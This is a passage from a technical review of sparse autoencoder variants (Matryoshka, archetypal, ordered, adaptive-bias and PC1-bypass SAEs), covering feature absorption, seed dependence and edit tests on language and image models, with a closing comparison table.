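Matryoshka SAEs target feature absorption. Cui and colleagues' reweighting changes which reconstruction errors count most. Matryoshka training instead changes which latents have to produce the reconstruction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, who introduced the method for language models in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), put the latents in nested groups and minimise

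$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:\ell} \rVert^2$$

where $M$ is a short list of group sizes and $\hat{x}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents alone. With sizes of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, for example, the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activation without help, then the first 4,000, then all of them. Small groups have no room for a latent for every word, so they tend to learn general concepts.

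The earlier example with features A and B shows how this discourages absorption and encourages hedging. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with B on 10%. Suppose there are two latents and the group sizes are 1 and 2, so the latent for A has to reconstruct every input both alone and with the other latent. If it doesn't fire when B is present, the average error when it is used alone is 0.2. If it represents A and fires whenever A is present, that error is 0.1. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty somewhat, but it now doubles this error.

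The error is lower still, at 0.076, if the latent mixes in some B, exactly as in an SAE with only one latent. The full reconstruction has a lower error without this mixing, because the latent for B can add B where it is missing but can't subtract it where the latent for A wrongly added it. If the two errors count equally, the best direction is about $(0.99, 0.12)$, with half as much B as in the one-latent SAE. Each small group hedges like a narrow SAE. Giving the small groups less weight reduces the hedging but also weakens the protection against absorption.

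In Bussmann and colleagues' toy model, an ordinary SAE showed absorption and a Matryoshka SAE did not. In language models, Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but don't eliminate it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues measured an average absorption rate of 0.22 in their Matryoshka SAE and 0.24 in their Temporal SAE, which uses the same nested reconstruction with two groups.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results for Gemma 2 2B on SAEBench, a set of standard tests, where Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other types, with competitive reconstruction. They were also at or near the top on the benchmark's two editing tests, which remove latents to erase one concept or to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. The editing tests measure a classifier's answers, not the text that a model writes after an edit.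 Chanin's study of such benchmarks also found that several of their measures were noisy or failed to track how well an SAE recovers known features.

### Tying latents to the data

An ordinary decoder direction can point anywhere, which leaves many equally good solutions for different seeds to find. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the choice by building every decoder direction out of real activations. They group the training activations into 32,000 clusters, take the centre of each, and write all the decoder directions together as

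$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of centres. Training adjusts the weights but not the centres. The relaxed version also learns $\Lambda$, a small correction of limited length, because averages of centres can't reach the most extreme activations.

On DINOv2, an image model, matched latents from different runs of the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK and 0.710 for ReLU with an L1 penalty. Its reconstruction was only slightly worse than TopK's, explaining 89.3% of the variance compared with 89.5%.

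Part of that agreement may come from the runs' shared starting point, because in the published pseudocode latent 1 starts at cluster centre 1, latent 2 at centre 2, and so on. But the method also did better on a test that doesn't compare runs. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether a single latent could detect each kind of object. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 94% for the relaxed version and 81% for TopK.

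They argue that a direction unrelated to any real activation may fail to engage the model's mechanisms, which would be a reason to prefer archetypal latents for editing. Their main experiments don't test this and cover only image models. One of their measurements also suggests that steering with one archetypal latent would tend to change the scores of many others, because the latents' directions have a large shared component. The stable rank of a set of directions is their total squared length divided by the largest amount that lies along any one direction. It was 5.9 for the archetypal SAE and 142 for TopK, so about 17% of the squared length lay along a single direction in the archetypal SAE, compared with 0.7% in TopK.

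### Putting latents in order

Matryoshka training doesn't determine the order of latents within a group. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) removes this freedom by treating every latent as the end of its own group. The loss is a weighted average of $\lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:\ell} \rVert^2$ over every length $\ell$, where $\hat{x}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from the first $\ell$ latents. A latent near the front affects almost every term, so the loss depends on which latent is there.

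They state a theorem that an SAE with the lowest possible loss recovers the true features in order, from most to least common. It assumes that the activations are exact sums of a few features and that no other equally sparse decomposition exists. But the proof doesn't show that minimizing the loss puts common features first, and it may not. Suppose one feature is present on half of all inputs at strength 1, and another is present on a tenth at strength 3. The two are at right angles and never occur together. If the SAE can use only its first latent, the average squared error is 0.9 when that latent represents the common feature and 0.5 when it represents the rare one, so the loss is lowest with the rare feature first.

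In a synthetic test with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true features, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Results on language models were more mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the latents near the front of the ordered SAEs were more stable across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the 1,024th and 2,048th latent, and the ordered SAEs were less stable overall. Their reconstruction was also slightly worse, so the researchers compared checkpoints with similar error.

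The order of the latents was more reproducible, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between runs. That isn't enough to find a latent by its number, because with 4,096 latents it still corresponds to a typical shift of about 750 places. The correlation rose to almost 1 when two SAEs started from the same weights, even with different training datasets. The researchers suspect that the later latents hardly move from their starting positions.

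### Keeping the latents of several runs

An ensemble averages the reconstructions of several SAEs, which avoids having to choose between runs. The result is in effect one larger SAE with all their latents, where each latent's contribution is divided by the number of SAEs. If a latent appears in half of all runs, an ensemble of five has a 97% chance of containing it.

Combining SAEs this way doesn't make any latent more reproducible, and the extra copies complicate editing. If all five SAEs contain a near-copy of the same latent, ablating one removes only about a fifth of their combined contribution, so an editor has to find and ablate the others too. The number of active latents per token also grows fivefold. Latents specific to one run accumulate, and they can't be reliably identified by their firing rates. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a match in any other SAE fired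 more often than those shared by every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooling avoids most of these problems by dropping near-copies and keeping only the latents that recur most.

### Controlling how often each latent fires

TopK controls how many latents are active on a token but not how often each one fires. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control firing rates directly. They divide the latents into ten groups and give each group a target, from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%. They train the weights on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm checks how often each latent has fired. It lowers the encoder bias of any latent that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of any that almost never fires. Latents in groups with high targets can then learn common features, while those in groups with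 low targets learn rare ones.

The researchers prove that a simplified version recovers every feature. It has a single group, a fixed bias and the same weights for encoding and decoding, and it trains only those weights. The main assumptions about the data are:

- Each activation is an exact sum of a small, bounded number of features, with non-negative strengths.
- The feature directions are random, so they are nearly at right angles to one another.
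- All features are about equally common, and each is often strong when it is present.
- No feature is present on more than a small share of another feature's inputs. With $n$ features, the share must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The limit on co-occurrence excludes the cases that cause absorption and hedging. With 10,000 features, the limit is 1%, but "starts with S" is present in 100% of the inputs that contain "short". In simulations with 256 features, where the limit is about 6%, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

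The theorem also applies only to very wide SAEs. Even in the most favourable case, the SAE must have roughly $n^{1.5}$ latents for $n$ features, or a million for 10,000 features, although the simulations succeeded with far fewer. The proof shows that training can find the right features when they are well separated, but it doesn't cover the concepts that SAEs most often mix.

Chen and colleagues found that SAEs with adaptive biases needed little tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B and reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs. Their latents were also more consistent across three runs. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had even more consistent latents in three of the four comparisons, but reconstructed activations less well. This result fits Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of sparsity rules. Chen and colleagues measured consistency only on the latents with the most extreme activations, at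 most 0.3% of the total, or about 200 latents. Their main experiments don't include edits.

### Massive activations

Language models produce a few extremely large activation values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations help the model direct attention to a token that carries little meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these activations distort two common ways of evaluating SAEs. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

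TopK training doesn't push an SAE to represent PC1 with a single latent. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and the activation is $(14, 0)$. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ can reconstruct it with an activation of 14. Two latents with directions $(0.28, 0.96)$ and $(0.28, -0.96)$ can also reconstruct it, each with an activation of 25, because their vertical parts cancel. Ablating the first of these two leaves $(7, -24)$, which has a large vertical component that the original activation lacked. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles, and different seeds produce different sets of them.

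Tiles dominate rankings of the most important latents because ablating one does so much damage. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most increased the prediction error had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Tiles make up only about 1% of active latents, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more for reconstruction. Over all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between importance and recurrence.

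PC1 also inflates reconstruction scores. If it accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the unexplained share of the total variance. This factor is roughly 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Among public SAEs, the factor was typically about 2 for Gemma Scope 2 and close to 1 for the original Gemma Scope.

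The researchers' remedy is to bypass PC1. They subtract the average activation $\mu$ and the PC1 part, train the SAE on

$$x' = (x - \mu) - v_1\,\bigl(v_1 \cdot (x - \mu)\bigr)$$

where $v_1$ is the PC1 direction, and add both parts back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Over all latents, the share with a match remained between 44% and 68%, so the bypass mainly changes which latents a ranking selects. Most seed dependence remains.

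An L1 penalty also discourages tiles, because the pair in the example has a total activation of 50, compared with 14 for one aligned latent. Adding the penalty to a TopK autoencoder on GPT-2 raised the top-50 match rate from 6% to 95% with almost no change in reconstruction. But in a separate GPT-2 experiment, the same coefficient left only 53 latents alive, so it needs careful tuning.

Someone with an existing SAE can filter the ranking instead of retraining. Excluding every latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01 removed at most 4% of the active latents and raised the top-50 match rate to between 77.5% and 96%.

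To test edits, Delisle and Tan used subject–verb agreement. After "The key to the cabinets", a model should prefer "is" to "are". From the top 50 latents in each ranking, they chose five whose edits best switched the verb on a separate set of sentences. They then copied those latents' activations from a sentence with a different subject, such as "The keys to the cabinets":

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \sum_{j} \bigl(z_j^{\text{donor}} - z_j\bigr)\, d_j$$

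An edit succeeded if it switched the preferred verb and copying from a control sentence did not. In the control sentence, only the other noun had changed ("The key to the cabinet"). The table gives success rates at $\lambda = 1$ before the slash and at $\lambda = 2$ after it.

| Model | Ordinary ranking | PC1-aligned latents left out | Retrained with bypass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0% / 0% | 9% / 49% | 7% / 49% |
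| Pythia-160M | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% / 0% | 32% / 73% | 38% / 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% / 1% | 4% / 47% | 2% / 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65% / 79% | 65% / 79% | 64% / 78% |

Leaving out the PC1-aligned latents worked about as well as retraining, and better in Qwen. So the ordinary SAEs already contained latents that could change the verb, but the ranking had placed the PC1-aligned ones above them. Strength mattered at least as much as the choice of SAE, since doubling it raised success in GPT-2 from under 10% to about half. Using one latent worked almost as well as using five.

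The experiment also tested whether an edit carries over to another SAE. When the researchers replaced the chosen latents with their closest matches from an SAE trained with a different seed, success rates hardly changed. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, those matches had an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.96, so the result doesn't show that edits would still work with matches near the usual cutoff of 0.7. The task is also narrow, with two possible answers and one kind of control, and it doesn't measure whether the edited model still writes well.

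### Comparing the methods

The gains below come from different models and measures, so their sizes aren't comparable across rows.

| Method | Fault targeted | Measured gain | Cost | Evidence on edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal SAEs | Unsteady firing across tokens | Largest jump falls from 0.15 to 0.10 in high-level latents (Gemma 2 2B) | Less steady low-level latents; two tokens per training example | Better tradeoff between concept and coherence over 30 concepts, with unequal labels |
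| Matryoshka SAEs | Absorption | Much less absorption and splitting on SAEBench | More hedging in the small groups | At or near the top on two tests that remove latents and check a classifier |
| Archetypal SAEs | Seed dependence | Similarity between runs of 0.93, against 0.54 for TopK (DINOv2) | Directions crowd together; part of the gain may come from shared starting points | None in the main experiments, which cover only image models |
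| Ordered SAEs | Seed dependence | More stable early latents and a more reproducible order | Less stable later latents; slightly worse reconstruction; more computation | None in the main experiments |
| Adaptive biases | Mixed meaning and seed dependence | More consistent than TopK at similar reconstruction | Usually less consistent than an L1 penalty; the proof excludes features that often occur together | None in the main experiments |
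| PC1 bypass | Seed-dependent latents at the top of importance rankings | Top-50 match rate of at least 73%, up from at most 39.5%, in affected models | Retraining; little effect on seed dependence overall | Verb edits rise from 0% to between 2% and 38% in three models, with no gain in two |
| Leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking | The same | Top-50 match rate of at least 77.5% | No retraining, and no better reconstruction | Verb edits rise from 0% to between 4% and 32% in the same three models |
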